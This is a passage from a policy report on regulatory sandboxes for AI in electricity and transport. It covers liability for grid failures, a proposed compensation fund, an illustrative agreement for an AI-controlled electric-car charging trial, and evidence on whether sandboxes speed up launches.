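The losses also differ in kind. A power cut can spoil food, stop a factory or injure someone who depends on medical equipment. A voltage surge can destroy appliances. A forecasting error may cause no physical damage but force a supplier to buy electricity at a high price. Market rules deal with part of this problem, because a company whose purchases do not match its customers' demand pays an imbalance charge regardless of fault. But if the error raises prices for other companies, they usually have no claim against the company that made it.

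Laws and contracts often limit what customers can recover. German rules for low-voltage customers presume that the network company was at fault when a power cut damages property, but cap its liability for ordinary carelessness at €5,000 per customer. They also cap the total for each event according to the size of the network, at €30 million for a company with 300,000 customers. If a failure did €2,000 of damage in each of 20,000 homes, the total would be €40 million, and each household would receive €1,500. A shop can recover lost income only if the company was grossly careless, and the limits on the total are then even tighter.

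British network companies make fixed payments to customers after long power cuts, and customers do not have to prove fault. The payments depend on how long the cut lasted, not on what the customer lost. Industry agreements generally prevent companies from claiming lost profit from each other and cap claims for physical damage.

People outside the contract can have even less protection. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. He had a contract with the utility, Con Edison, for electricity in his flat, but his landlord held the contract for the shared areas. In 1985 New York's highest court ruled that Con Edison owed him no duty of care on the stairs, because the court wanted to keep liability for a citywide blackout within manageable limits.

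Under EU product liability law, households can claim against a network company for appliances destroyed by a surge without proving that the company was careless. Electricity counts as a product, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that the French network company Enedis was its producer because it changed the voltage before delivery. A power cut is harder to fit into this law, since the customer has received no electricity rather than defective electricity.

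Limits on liability keep charges down for all customers, because network companies would charge more if they had to cover every loss from a blackout. But the limits were designed for ordinary supply, and a trial adds a risk that most people on the network did not agree to take. Public money does not necessarily compensate them either. Germany's SINTEG programme, for example, reimbursed participants for their own financial disadvantages, which would not cover a neighbour's losses from a failed freezer.

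Trials of grid software also lack an equivalent of compulsory motor insurance. If a start-up causes losses greater than it can pay, the victims may get nothing from it even if they win in court. An authority could make insurance a condition of entry and require the participants to agree in advance which of them will compensate customers before the companies argue about the cause among themselves.

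### Strict liability after the sandbox

Strict liability makes developers pay for any harm their AI causes, even if they took due care. This protects victims, but critics argue that it can stop small developers from testing at all. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), Truby and colleagues argue in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* that strict liability would in effect ban the development of some AI whose reasoning nobody can easily inspect. They propose letting developers test in a sandbox first and considering liability only after a successful test.

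Leaving liability until after the trial works for a technical sandbox, where a mistake affects only simulated homes. It works badly on a street, where a vehicle may injure a cyclist during the test. Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act instead keeps participants liable throughout the experiment.

A successful test is also weaker evidence of later safety than the proposal seems to imply. Suppose a test fleet drives two million kilometres without an injury accident. Dividing three by the distance driven, a standard statistical rule, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.5 injury accidents per million kilometres. The rate for all German road traffic is about 0.4, so the result is consistent with a vehicle more than three times as dangerous as average traffic. A good argument for strict liability after the sandbox is that it gives the developer a reason to keep looking for faults that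 the trial missed. But a start-up that could not afford the risk before the trial may not be able to afford it afterwards either.

### Should a public fund pay?

Tran proposes that the state should pay for some of the harm. Tran compares five schemes, in the EU, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and finds that they mostly leave participating companies liable. Only Utah's scheme addresses the state's own liability, ruling it out for claims arising from a company's participation.

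Tran argues that the exemptions many sandboxes grant can make it harder for victims to prove carelessness. Victims often do so by showing that a company broke a safety rule. If the regulator has suspended the rule, they lose that evidence, and a court may take the regulator's approval as a sign that the company behaved reasonably. AI makes carelessness harder still to prove, because even its developers may be unable to explain a harmful output, and the data supplier, developer and operator may each have followed accepted practice. A small company may also be unable to pay compensation.

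The state designs the sandbox, supervises the tests and promotes them for the public's benefit. Tran concludes that the state should share responsibility through a fund that pays victims without requiring proof of fault. The fund would complement companies' liability without replacing it.

The model for the fund is the US programme for vaccine injuries, created in 1986. By 1984, lawsuits had left only one American manufacturer of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The programme gave injured people a simpler route to compensation and helped keep vaccines available. Tran also expects a fund to collect useful data on claims, and companies to disclose incidents more readily if they feared lawsuits less.

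The point about exemptions applies only to some trials. The EU's AI sandboxes and Ofgem's technical sandbox do not suspend safety rules, and victims of driverless vehicles in Germany and Britain do not need to prove carelessness. Exemptions matter more in a live trial under Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox, where a household might need to rely on a rule that Ofgem had relaxed.

Even with a compensation fund, someone would still have to show what caused the harm. With vaccines, officials can list recognised injuries and when they usually appear. After a power cut, the companies may disagree about whether the algorithm, a cable or a storm caused it, and the fund would have to investigate before paying.

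The American vaccine programme is also financed differently, by a small tax on each of the many millions of doses sold. A sandbox with ten small trials cannot spread the cost of a serious accident that way, so taxpayers would have to cover it.

If taxpayers compensate victims, companies might have less reason to be careful. Tran replies that deterring carelessness and compensating victims are different aims that the state can pursue separately. That is true in principle, but an EU participant that follows its plan is already safe from fines. If a fund also paid its victims, the company would face little financial penalty for an accident unless the fund could reclaim the money from careless companies.

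Tran acknowledges that the argument is mainly conceptual, and that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back innovation or produce pressing cases. For road trials, extending the British insurer's duty so that it covers test vehicles with safety drivers would probably do more than a new fund, and at less public cost. The case for a fund is stronger for grid trials, because the limits on liability can leave victims uncompensated even when everyone agrees on the cause. A government could start with a fund that pays the part of a household's loss above the legal cap, for trials that its own regulator has approved.

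## What would the terms look like for a trial of AI-controlled electric-car charging?

Smart charging software decides when a plugged-in electric car draws power, usually by waiting until electricity is cheap or the network has spare capacity. Testing it involves both energy and transport, because a mistake can overload a cable or leave somebody without a usable car in the morning. In the illustrative trial described here, an AI system controls the home charging of 4,000 cars in Great Britain for a year from autumn 2027, to ease pressure on the grid.

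Real trials have been both smaller and larger. Electric Nation had 673 drivers over 18 months, according to Western Power Distribution's *Electric Nation findings call for EV tariffs to save motorists money*. CrowdFlex, led by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, had 33,060 participants in summer 2025. According to NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025), the supplier OVO and the charging company Ohme controlled the cars' charging automatically. Drivers set the time their car had to be ready, and some earned a few pounds a week for plugging in more often.

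### What an error would cost on the electricity market

Suppose that 60% of the cars are plugged in and each can charge at 7 kW:

- 4,000 cars × 60% × 7 kW = 16.8 MW
- 16.8 MW × half an hour = 8.4 MWh

If the software wrongly starts all these cars at once, the supplier must pay the imbalance price for the electricity they use, because it has not already bought it. That price peaked at £250 per MWh on 16 August 2026, according to NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026). At that price, the error would cost £2,100. At £175, the average price of the extra power in NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026), it would cost about £1,470. The net loss would be smaller, because the cars needed most of this electricity anyway.

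The 60% assumption is high. In CrowdFlex, OVO's paid participants kept their cars plugged in for about 40% of the hours between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. When NESO wanted cars to use more power, these cars drew only about 0.7 kW each on average, including those that were away or already full.

| Assumption | Power | Energy in half an hour | Cost at £250 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% plugged in, 7 kW each | 16.8 MW | 8.4 MWh | £2,100 |
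| 40% plugged in, 7 kW each | 11.2 MW | 5.6 MWh | £1,400 |
| 0.7 kW averaged over all 4,000 cars | 2.8 MW | 1.4 MWh | £350 |

The 0.7 kW average is a better estimate of the grid's gain, but the safety limits should assume 7 kW per car, because a fault can start charging every plugged-in car that isn't full.

The AI might reduce peak demand only slightly. When NESO wanted less demand, OVO's automatic control cut it by 0.038 kW per car, which would be about 150 kW for 4,000 cars. OVO had already moved most charging away from expensive hours, so there was little left to cut. The AI would probably be more useful for absorbing surplus wind power at night.

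### Why one street matters more than the total

If 40 of the cars share a transformer with 120 homes and 24 of those cars start charging together, they draw 168 kW. In half an hour they use 84 kWh, which costs £21 at the same price.

Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, simulated a network of 120 homes with transformers rated at 100 and 315 kVA (for car chargers, 1 kVA is roughly 1 kW). The 24 cars alone would overload the smaller transformer. The larger one could supply them, but if all 40 cars charged at once, it would have less than 0.3 kW left for each home.

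The simulations used real charging data from 96 homes, where software scheduled charging for the cheapest hours of each household's tariff. This created a new peak at about 1 a.m. Once 30% of homes had an electric car, that peak was higher than the usual evening peak in every network the team modelled. The share in the example is 33%, so the AI could cause an overload while working as intended, and a limit on the fleet's total power would not prevent it.

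If all 4,000 cars were clustered like this, they would depend on 100 transformers serving 12,000 homes. If, in the worst case, every transformer failed and each home lost £200 worth of food and appliances, the damage would be £2.4 million, more than a thousand times the market cost of the same error.

### The agreement

The figures in these terms are illustrative.

| Term | What the parties agree |
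|---|---|
| Parties | The supplier leads. A developer runs the AI, a charger company passes on its instructions, and the local network company sets limits. |
| Exemption | One named rule, for this trial only, with an end date |
| Data | Each party supplies only what the AI needs, with codes instead of names and addresses |
| Limits on the AI | It charges each car to 30% immediately, then meets the driver's chosen time. No more than ten of the 40 cars on a street charge at once, and this cap takes priority. |
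| Human override | Drivers can ask to charge at once, within the street cap. The supplier and the network company can each switch off the AI. |
| Stop conditions | The AI stops on any street that exceeds its cap, and everywhere if 2% of plugged-in cars miss their ready time in one night or if data leaks |
| Incident reports | Power cuts to Ofgem within 24 hours, and leaks of personal data to the data-protection regulator within 72 |
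| Insurance | At least £3 million for any one event |
| Customer redress | £50 and reasonable travel costs for a car that isn't ready, and compensation for any household that loses power |
| Exit | Drivers can leave at any time. The companies delete a driver's data within 30 days, apart from records needed for an open claim. |

#### Parties and exemptions

NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025) describes a trial that similarly brought together a supplier, a charging company and two network companies. In the example, the supplier leads because it has contracts with the drivers and a licence that Ofgem can enforce. The network company also has to sign because it knows what each transformer can carry.

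Ofgem has less power over the developer, which holds no licence, but the government plans to change this. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), companies will be able to apply for a load control licence from March 2027 and will need one from March 2028. In a 2026 notice with the same title, the department separates companies that create or change the signals to an appliance from those that contract with the customer. The developer would be in the first group and the supplier in the second. The charger company might also need a licence if it enforces the street cap by changing the AI's instructions.

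The department proposes to exempt companies that control appliances only for the customer's benefit. The example trial would not qualify, because it also provides a service to the network company. Since the trial would still be running in March 2028, the companies should apply by June 2027. According to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, Ofgem has decided that any application it has not processed within nine months succeeds automatically.

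A company needs no exemption to delay a customer's charging with her consent, and OVO already sells this as an add-on to its tariff. A company may need one to sell the resulting flexibility in a way the market rules don't allow. In 2022, for example, Ofgem gave Centrica a temporary exemption to trade the flexibility of storage heaters in homes whose suppliers did not settle their electricity use by the half-hour.

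An exemption can be narrow. For a trial of on-street car chargers, Ofgem (2021) released two network companies from one licence condition on connection charges, but only for chargers in that trial and for no more than two years. The companies still had to follow the rest of the method for setting charges.

#### Data and limits on the software

The supplier provides the tariff, the charger company provides plug-in times and electricity use, and the network company provides the load on each transformer. Drivers set the time they need their cars ready. The AI needs data on which cars share a transformer but not the drivers' addresses, so the network company can replace each address with a transformer code. Home charging doesn't require the car's location history either.

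The street cap adapts a proposal by Samende and colleagues, in which the network company allocates capacity to a charging company and pays it to keep its use between 40% and 70% of that allocation. For a street allocated 100 kW, the upper limit is 70 kW, enough for ten cars to charge at once.

Drivers would lose little on an ordinary night. If the 24 plugged-in cars each need 15 kWh, roughly what Ohme's paid customers used per session, together they need 360 kWh. Ten cars charging at a time can take 420 kWh in six hours of cheap electricity. The charger company should enforce the cap in its own system, so that a fault in the AI alone cannot override it.

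The agreement should also specify whether the AI may take power out of the cars. Vehicle-to-grid chargers allow this, and each car could switch from drawing 7 kW to supplying 7 kW, changing the street's net load by 14 kW. Permitting it would require further terms on battery wear and payment for the exported electricity. The example trial allows charging only.

#### Override, stop conditions and reports

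If all the chargers start at once when somebody switches off the AI, the override causes a surge in demand. Each charger should therefore store a timetable that works without an internet connection, with start times staggered between chargers across the night. New home chargers in Britain already add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default, but that is too short to help much. A car needs about two hours to take 15 kWh, so the charging times would still overlap.

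Some faults cause no overload. In late August 2025 a fault in OVO's system wrongly removed 725 customers from CrowdFlex, so for the last month of the trial the AI did not control their cars during events and they could not earn payments. Staff found the fault because an unusually high number of customers appeared to have opted out. The parties should also investigate any sudden fall in the number of cars under control, and pay drivers for rewards they missed.

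If the trial uses Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox, the companies must evaluate the trial, including how customers responded. Ofgem publishes a summary of each trial but not its decision document. The parties could agree to publish more, such as the number of nights on which a street exceeded its cap.

#### Insurance, redress and exit

The insurance has to cover failures on many streets at once, because one error can affect every charger. The £3 million minimum is enough for the worst case of £2.4 million, but an insurer might want a small first phase before offering that much cover.

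Neighbours don't sign the agreement, but the parties can give them enforceable rights under it. In England and Wales, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets people outside a contract enforce a term that is meant to benefit them. A household without a car could then claim for spoiled frozen food without proving which company was careless.

Drivers will leave throughout the trial. About 22% of OVO's participants dropped out of CrowdFlex in twelve weeks, mostly because they changed supplier or cancelled the charging add-on. At that rate, the example trial would lose almost 900 drivers in its first three months, so the companies need a procedure for deleting one person's data while the trial continues.

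### Failure 1: all the cars charge at once

Suppose a faulty software update disables both the AI's schedule and the street caps, and 2,400 cars start charging at 1 a.m. Fuses blow on several streets with small transformers.

The supplier answers to Ofgem for the trial, and the network company answers to it for the power cuts under its own licence. From March 2028, Ofgem could also act directly against the developer. The supplier pays the £2,100 market cost and reclaims it from the developer. The trial's insurer compensates the households, then tries to recover the money from whichever company caused the fault. The network company must also make its usual fixed payments if the power cuts last long enough.

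The agreement cannot settle how to divide the loss with companies outside the trial. Ten other cars on the street might have been charging on a cheap night tariff, adding 70 kW to the trial's 168 kW. Their suppliers never agreed to a cap, and may argue that nothing would have gone wrong without the trial. A failed transformer might also have been in poor condition already. The parties can agree that the network company pays if its records were wrong, but they will still need an engineer to establish what happened.

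### Failure 2: a leak of location data

If an attacker copied the developer's files and they identified cars only by code, the attacker would learn when unidentified cars were plugged in. But if an engineer had kept a list of addresses to help with faulty chargers, the attacker could also tell when thousands of homes were likely to be empty.

The supplier and the developer both answer to the data-protection regulator. The developer is responsible for the list, because keeping it went beyond the supplier's instructions. As a last resort, Ofgem would be able to revoke a load control licence for breaches of network security rules.

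If both companies were at fault, harmed drivers can claim compensation from either, and the companies then divide the cost under their agreement. The redress term cannot stop a driver from claiming more in court or protect either company from a fine. It also cannot set a fair value on the harm in advance, since one driver might be burgled and another might pay for new locks because she no longer feels safe. Deleting the developer's files would not remove the attacker's copy of the data.

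### Failure 3: an empty battery

A driver asks for an 80% charge by 7 a.m. The car's battery is at 10%, but the manufacturer's server wrongly reports 80%, so the software never starts charging it.

The supplier is responsible for this because it made the promise to the driver. Ofgem is unlikely to investigate one flat battery, but repeated failures could show that the supplier treats customers unfairly. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Load Control Licence* gives guidance on fair treatment, complaints and support for vulnerable customers under the planned licence.

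The supplier pays the £50 and the taxi fare. If the same error affected 2% of the plugged-in cars, 48 drivers would be due £2,400 before travel costs. That is more than the market cost of starting all 2,400 cars at once. The supplier cannot recover this money under the agreement, because the car manufacturer hasn't signed it. The companies could reduce the risk by checking the battery reading against how much electricity the car has recently taken.

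A fixed payment also doesn't settle larger losses. The driver might miss a hospital appointment or lose a day's pay, and a court might have to decide whether the supplier should have foreseen the loss. The supplier could turn away people who rely on their cars for medical care, but the trial would then provide no evidence on whether the service is safe for them.

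## Do sandboxes get AI into service sooner?

Even if the car-charging trial succeeds and the supplier offers the service nationwide in 2030, that won't show that the sandbox sped up the launch. The supplier might have launched just as early without the sandbox, or preparing for it might have delayed the launch by a year. Speed here covers the wait between application and trial, the time from trial to full rollout, and the share of trials that reach full rollout. Full rollout means that any suitable customer can get the service under permanent rules.

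A scheme can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a regulator admits projects within a month but takes four years to change the rule behind the exemption, the delay comes after admission instead of before it.

No study appears to compare sandbox projects for AI in energy and transport with similar projects outside sandboxes. The strongest evidence comes from finance and covers money raised, not time saved.

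### Start-up funding in the UK's financial sandbox

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the FCA's sandbox helped young financial technology companies raise capital. Between November 2016 and July 2019, 375 companies applied and the FCA accepted 118, in five groups. The study used the 56 start-ups with enough data and recorded how much each raised in every quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

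The staggered entry dates provided a comparison. When the first group entered, the later groups were still outside, although the FCA would eventually accept them too. The team could therefore compare companies that were all good enough for the sandbox. In simplified form, it estimated:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × *after entry* + company effect + quarter effect + error

*After entry* is 1 once a company has joined the sandbox and 0 before. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, such as a founder with wealthy contacts. The quarter effect removes changes that affect every company, such as a boom in venture capital. β is then the change that follows entry.

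Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or $700,000 at the average deal size. A start-up had a 6.1% chance of raising money in any given quarter, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. Comparing sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never entered gave almost the same result. In early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox companies were still in business, compared with 60% of the similar companies.

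The 15% estimate is less solid than it looks because its size depends partly on the units used for funding. Most companies raise nothing in most quarters, and when a company goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the left side of the equation rises by 0.69 if amounts are in millions of dollars but by 13.8 if they are in dollars. The higher chance of raising money doesn't have this problem, and the team also found a positive effect with models that suit data with many zeros.

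Selection is a bigger concern for the survival figures. The FCA picked companies with genuine innovations and well-developed test plans, which might have lasted longer anyway. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so the team could not use them as a comparison.

The staggered design deals with much of this for funding, but not with timing. A company probably applies when its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested. Funding did not rise before entry, so early entrants were not already pulling ahead, but entry and investor interest could still have coincided. Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry is not random.

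The sandbox may also have affected companies that never joined it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits beyond the participants. If outsiders gained too, comparing participants with them understates the sandbox's effect. If participants instead took investors away from outsiders, the comparison overstates the effect, though Cornelli and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sums were small relative to the venture capital market.

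#### Why the result may not carry over

Cornelli and colleagues had no systematic data on product launches, so their study cannot show that the sandbox got products to market sooner. The study is also not about AI, and the companies it describes include a mortgage broker, an invoice insurer and several blockchain platforms.

The gains in fundraising went mainly to small, young companies whose investors knew little about them. Companies belonging to large listed groups did not raise more after entering a sandbox. In energy, the lead participant is often an established company of that kind, and a network company recovers much of its spending through regulated charges instead of looking for investors. The finding is therefore most relevant to start-ups that supply the software. A regulator's attention might reassure their investors, and perhaps cautious utilities too.

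Moving from a sandbox to permanent operation is also simpler in finance, because a company that finishes an FCA test can apply to the same regulator for permanent authorisation. Software that controls thousands of heat pumps may need a change to an industry code, a network company's consent and new equipment in people's homes.

The FCA's own figures come closer to measuring launches. In 2017 it reported that about 90% of the companies in the first group that had finished testing went on towards a wider launch. That percentage leaves out companies that never finished. Across the first two groups, the FCA accepted 50 applications, and 41 led to a test.

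### Energy companies often needed an answer, not an exemption

Ofgem opened its earlier energy sandbox for applications twice in 2017. Ofgem's *Outcome of sandbox window 1* (2018) gives the results of the first round:

- 30 innovators expressed interest.
- 22 received feedback on how their idea could work under existing rules.
- Three received the offer of a sandbox.

The two rounds of Ofgem's sandbox drew 67 expressions of interest in total. According to Ofgem's *Insights from running the regulatory sandbox* (2018), most of the innovators could go ahead without a sandbox, and in a few cases Ofgem could not help.

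Judging by their descriptions, these were not AI trials. Some were trials of local electricity trading, which test who may sell electricity to whom. One of the first three sandboxes went to a group led by EDF Energy's research arm for a platform on which neighbours could trade electricity, according to New Power's *Innovation 'sandbox' finds most ideas need more help, not regulation change*. Later participants included BP and British Gas, and Current News' *BP and British Gas named among new regulatory sandbox participants* described local energy marketplaces as an area of particular interest.

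The scheme admitted only one in ten applicants, but its most useful work may have been with those it did not admit. A company that learns within a few weeks that no rule stands in its way may save more time than one that spends a year in a trial. Launch dates for the 22 companies would show whether they used the time saved to launch sooner.

Japan has a similar pattern. Its economy ministry (経済産業省) runs a sandbox and a separate service that tells companies whether a rule applies to their plans. By March 2026 the ministry had approved 21 sandbox projects and given 302 answers through the other service, according to its *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果* (2026). In the last twelve months of that period, it gave 15 answers but approved no sandbox projects.

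The consultancy CEPA (2021) evaluated the Innovation Link, the Ofgem team that ran the sandbox. It surveyed and interviewed organisations that had used the service and found that they struggled to navigate the energy sector and Ofgem itself. That supports the idea that a lack of information is an obstacle. But CEPA asked only organisations that had used the service, and companies that gave up before contacting Ofgem might have described other obstacles.

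#### What SINTEG's exemption clause achieved

Germany's SINTEG programme was large enough to have produced better evidence. Bauknecht (2020), in *Experiences from Germany*, identified a problem with experimental clauses such as SINTEG's reimbursement ordinance. If a clause applies only when an expected future problem occurs, such as too much wind power on the grid, companies get little time to experiment while the problem is still rare. A wider clause would give them more time but make it easier to claim money for things they would have done anyway. Bauknecht also argued that regulators should plan from the start how an experiment will be evaluated, which is difficult if the exemption exists only to get one technology running.

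*Handlungsempfehlungen der SINTEG-Schaufenster zur Anpassung des Rechtsrahmens* (Umpfenbach, Sina and colleagues, 2021) compiles the model regions' recommendations for changing energy law. There is little public evidence on how many companies used the ordinance or how many SINTEG services continued after the ordinance expired, so nobody can calculate a rollout rate for the largest set of live energy trials in Europe.

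Ofgem's AI technical sandbox has no results yet, and Ofgem (2026) intends any future results to inform later decisions rather than determine them.

### From first permit to paid driverless rides

Driverless taxis are clearly AI, and their permits have public dates. These are the milestones for the first paid driverless services in two American states:

| Company and state | First permit | Permit to test without a driver | Paid driverless rides for the public |
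|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California | September 2014 | October 2018 | August 2023 |
| Cruise, California | 2015 | October 2020 | June 2022 |
| Waymo, Arizona | January 2018, for a ride service | None required | October 2020 |

In California, Waymo began charging for driverless rides almost nine years after getting its first test permit and nearly five years after getting its driverless one. Cruise took twenty months to go from its driverless permit to paid rides, but it lost its driverless permits in October 2023, sixteen months after it began charging.

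Waymo began paid driverless rides in Arizona almost three years earlier than in California, but it is unclear how much of that gap came from Arizona's lighter rules. The state required little beyond a permit to run a ride service. Waymo also chose the suburbs of Phoenix for its first service, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry. San Francisco has hills, fog and dense traffic, so the technology might have needed longer there under any rules.

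How soon a service opens also depends heavily on how mature the company's system is. After California approved Waymo's extension to Los Angeles in March 2024, the company opened the service there to everyone within about eight months. Launches in later cities can rely on software and safety records that the first city helped to create. Long delays for early operators may therefore be due more to the state of the technology than to the permits.

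Neither state ran a sandbox in the strict sense. Singapore does, under rules from 2017, but a Grab vehicle on trial in Punggol still carried a safety operator in November 2026. This doesn't show that the sandbox slowed Singapore's companies either, because they started later than Waymo and with smaller fleets.

### What South Korea's figures measure

South Korea publishes more sandbox statistics than most countries. In 2019, the first year, companies filed 278 applications and the government approved 195. Applicants withdrew 50, and the government rejected only 13, according to Asia Economy's *Increasing Accessibility to Regulatory Sandbox*. One rejected idea was a service for sending money abroad in Bitcoin.

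By the end of 2021 the government had approved 617 projects, of which 351 had launched and 125 had led to rule changes, according to Asia Economy's *KCCI and Office for Government Policy Coordination Hold 'Sandbox Entrepreneurs and Experts'*. In the sandbox for information and communications technology (ICT), companies launched 103 of 156 approved projects in the first two years and eight months, according to Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Approves 156 Projects Following ICT Regulatory Sandbox*.

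The 57% launch rate across all sectors may include services that still depend on the exemption. The 125 projects that led to new rules, 20% of approvals, are closer to full rollout. That share may understate success, because projects approved in late 2021 had hardly begun and some projects needed no rule change.

Few of these projects involved energy or transport AI. The government's showcase examples include a vending machine that sells medicines by video call (Asia Economy, *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases... Attracting 18 Trillion Won in Investment*, 2023). The transport ministry accounted for 102 of the 518 approvals that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry had supported by May 2025, but that number covers ideas of every kind (Asia Economy, *Regulatory Exemptions Boost Company Sales by KRW 1.9 Billion*).

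#### The wait before the trial

South Korean law gives officials 30 days to answer an application to the ICT sandbox. *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026) found that companies can wait more than a year, because ministries do much of their negotiating before the official period starts. One non-AI telephone service took over a year to get through. A start-up that makes AI care robots applied in May 2026 and was still in preliminary talks four months later, partly because officials could not agree whether the robot was a medical device. A grid algorithm that also controls cars could face a similar dispute between energy and transport ministries.

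Applications to the ICT sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025. Approvals fell from 51 to 45, with eight more in the first seven months of 2026. Meanwhile, Yun reports that demand for relief from rules that affect AI grew, with 12 new projects by July 2026, 11 of them involving AI, compared with four a year earlier. Some approvals went to near-copies of earlier projects, so a high count can include trials from which officials learned nothing new.

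#### Two AI cases with different outcomes

Developers of delivery robots and self-driving cars want to train their software on street footage that shows faces and number plates. In August 2022 South Korea let delivery robots film during trials, but only if the operators anonymised the recordings. Companies including the taxi-app firm Kakao Mobility later got permission through the sandbox to train on the original footage. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a law that will allow this use of personal data more widely, under strict conditions and with the data-protection commission's approval, according to *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026).

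This is the clearest case in South Korea of a sandbox exemption for transport AI turning into general law. The change took years, and the new law will not take effect until six months after its promulgation. 권, a patent attorney, argues that a sandbox should be judged by whether its trial data leads to new rules, not by how many approvals it grants. By that standard the robot trials did better than most, although parliament was also under pressure from the wider AI industry and might have acted without them.

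Driverless cars have moved more slowly. South Korea was the first country to set safety standards for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over, and it spent public money on research. Even so, its industry is not competitive internationally because it was slow to adopt newer AI methods, according to the transport ministry's plan, *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (국토교통부, 2026). Pilot zones have existed since 2020, but the government did not expect a bill letting driverless cars run outside them until December 2026. The government will first try out a licensing scheme for driverless service operators in the city of Gwangju in 2028, according to *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026).

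Permission to test was therefore not the main constraint. The zones let companies test on roads but could not supply the training data or computing power that the ministry now considers decisive. Japan's electric scooters, which involve no AI, got through the process faster. Companies tested them on university campuses from 2019, then on public roads, and a revised traffic law took effect in July 2023, according to 内閣官房's *規制のサンドボックス制度（新技術等実証制度）について* (2025). The scooters were finished products that the law classified badly, and four years of trials could settle how to classify them.

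### Sandboxes for AI in general

Spain created the legal basis for its AI sandbox in November 2023 but did not choose the first participants, twelve high-risk systems, until April 2025, 17 months later. In December 2025 its AI supervisory agency published 16 guides that drew on the pilot and explained how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Any company can use them, so the benefit extends beyond the twelve participants.

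The Spanish pilot cannot yet show whether participants launch sooner, because competitors don't have to meet the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses until December 2027. A test would compare how long the twelve companies and other companies take to comply once the duties apply.

Norway's data-protection authority has advised AI projects in its own sandbox since 2021. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, used the sandbox to work out how to explain a journey-suggestion app to passengers. The national welfare agency, NAV, brought a model that predicts how long people will be on sick leave. The authority concluded that NAV could probably use the model but had a doubtful legal basis for training it on past records. That finding slowed the project but was valuable, because NAV would otherwise have discovered the problem after launch.

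### Why success rates mislead

Schemes choose promising projects, so their participants would do better than average even if the sandbox had no effect. Suppose that 100 companies want to launch grid software. Thirty have strong products, 80% of which launch, and 70 have weak products, 30% of which launch. A regulator admits 20 of the strong companies and does nothing to help them. Sixteen of the 20 launch (80%), compared with 29 of the 80 companies outside (36%), so the sandbox seems to have more than doubled the launch rate.

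Official figures are often easy to misread. The Korean chamber of commerce, which helps companies apply for sandbox approval, calculated that approved companies gained an average of 14 employees and KRW 1.9 billion in sales each. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much similar companies grew over the same years.

Even more oddly, total investment rose from KRW 3.8 trillion at the end of 2021 to about 18 trillion in July 2023, while approvals rose by only about two-thirds. A few very large investments, or a change in the counting method, could explain the gap better than the sandbox could.

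A sandbox scheme looks better than it is if its report leaves out abandoned projects, and worse if the report counts projects approved last month as failures. Publishing results by year of entry would solve both problems, because readers could see how many of the projects that entered in 2023, for example, had launched after one, two and three years.

Sandboxes often come with funding and law reform. SINTEG's participants received substantial federal funding, so even a high rollout rate would not show what the ordinance contributed. If parliament changes a rule after a trial, it may already have been planning to do so. Companies may also delay projects until an announced sandbox opens, and participant counts would not show that delay.

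#### What a useful comparison would need

The finance study suggests a workable way to evaluate sandboxes. If a regulator has more good applicants than places, it can admit them in rounds and compare those inside with those still waiting. Drawing lots for the order would be better, because it would remove the suspicion that the regulator started with the strongest applicants. Every applicant would eventually get a place, although a start-up short of money might not survive the wait.

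Ofgem plans to run its AI pilot in rounds, so it could try this, but each round will include only a few projects. A study needs about 150 projects in each group to distinguish a launch rate of 75% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards. To reach that number, regulators in several countries would have to agree on what counts as a launch and then pool their records.

Smaller steps would still help. Ofgem already asks participants in its live sandbox to report how useful the scheme was, and says it may compare trials with similar features or customers. *Welche Regulierungen begünstigen Innovation?* (2025), a workshop paper on sandboxes from the Swiss evaluation society SEVAL, lists surveys, performance indicators and comparisons between scenarios among the available methods. To measure speed, a regulator mostly needs five dates for each project: application, admission, first test,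 last test and launch. It should also record them for rejected and abandoned projects, and for companies it told to go ahead without a sandbox.

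## Do sandboxes build trust?

Trust is harder to measure than speed, which a regulator can work out from a few dates for each project. One reason is that a sandbox affects three relationships. A company has to show unfinished work to a regulator that could punish it, and the regulator has to rely on what the company discloses. Authorities that share responsibility for a trial have to rely on each other. The public, including people who never agreed to take part, has to rely on the companies and the officials who supervise them.

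A scheme can improve one of these relationships while damaging another. Confidentiality, for example, may make engineers more open with officials but residents more suspicious. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence for each relationship.

| Relationship | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and regulators | Companies disclose problems that the regulator would not have found itself | High scores from companies that were admitted |
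| One authority and another | Authorities decide jointly and accept each other's findings | A signed cooperation agreement |
| The public and both | Repeated surveys in trial areas and in similar areas without a trial | Praise from participants or paying passengers |

### What participants think of regulators

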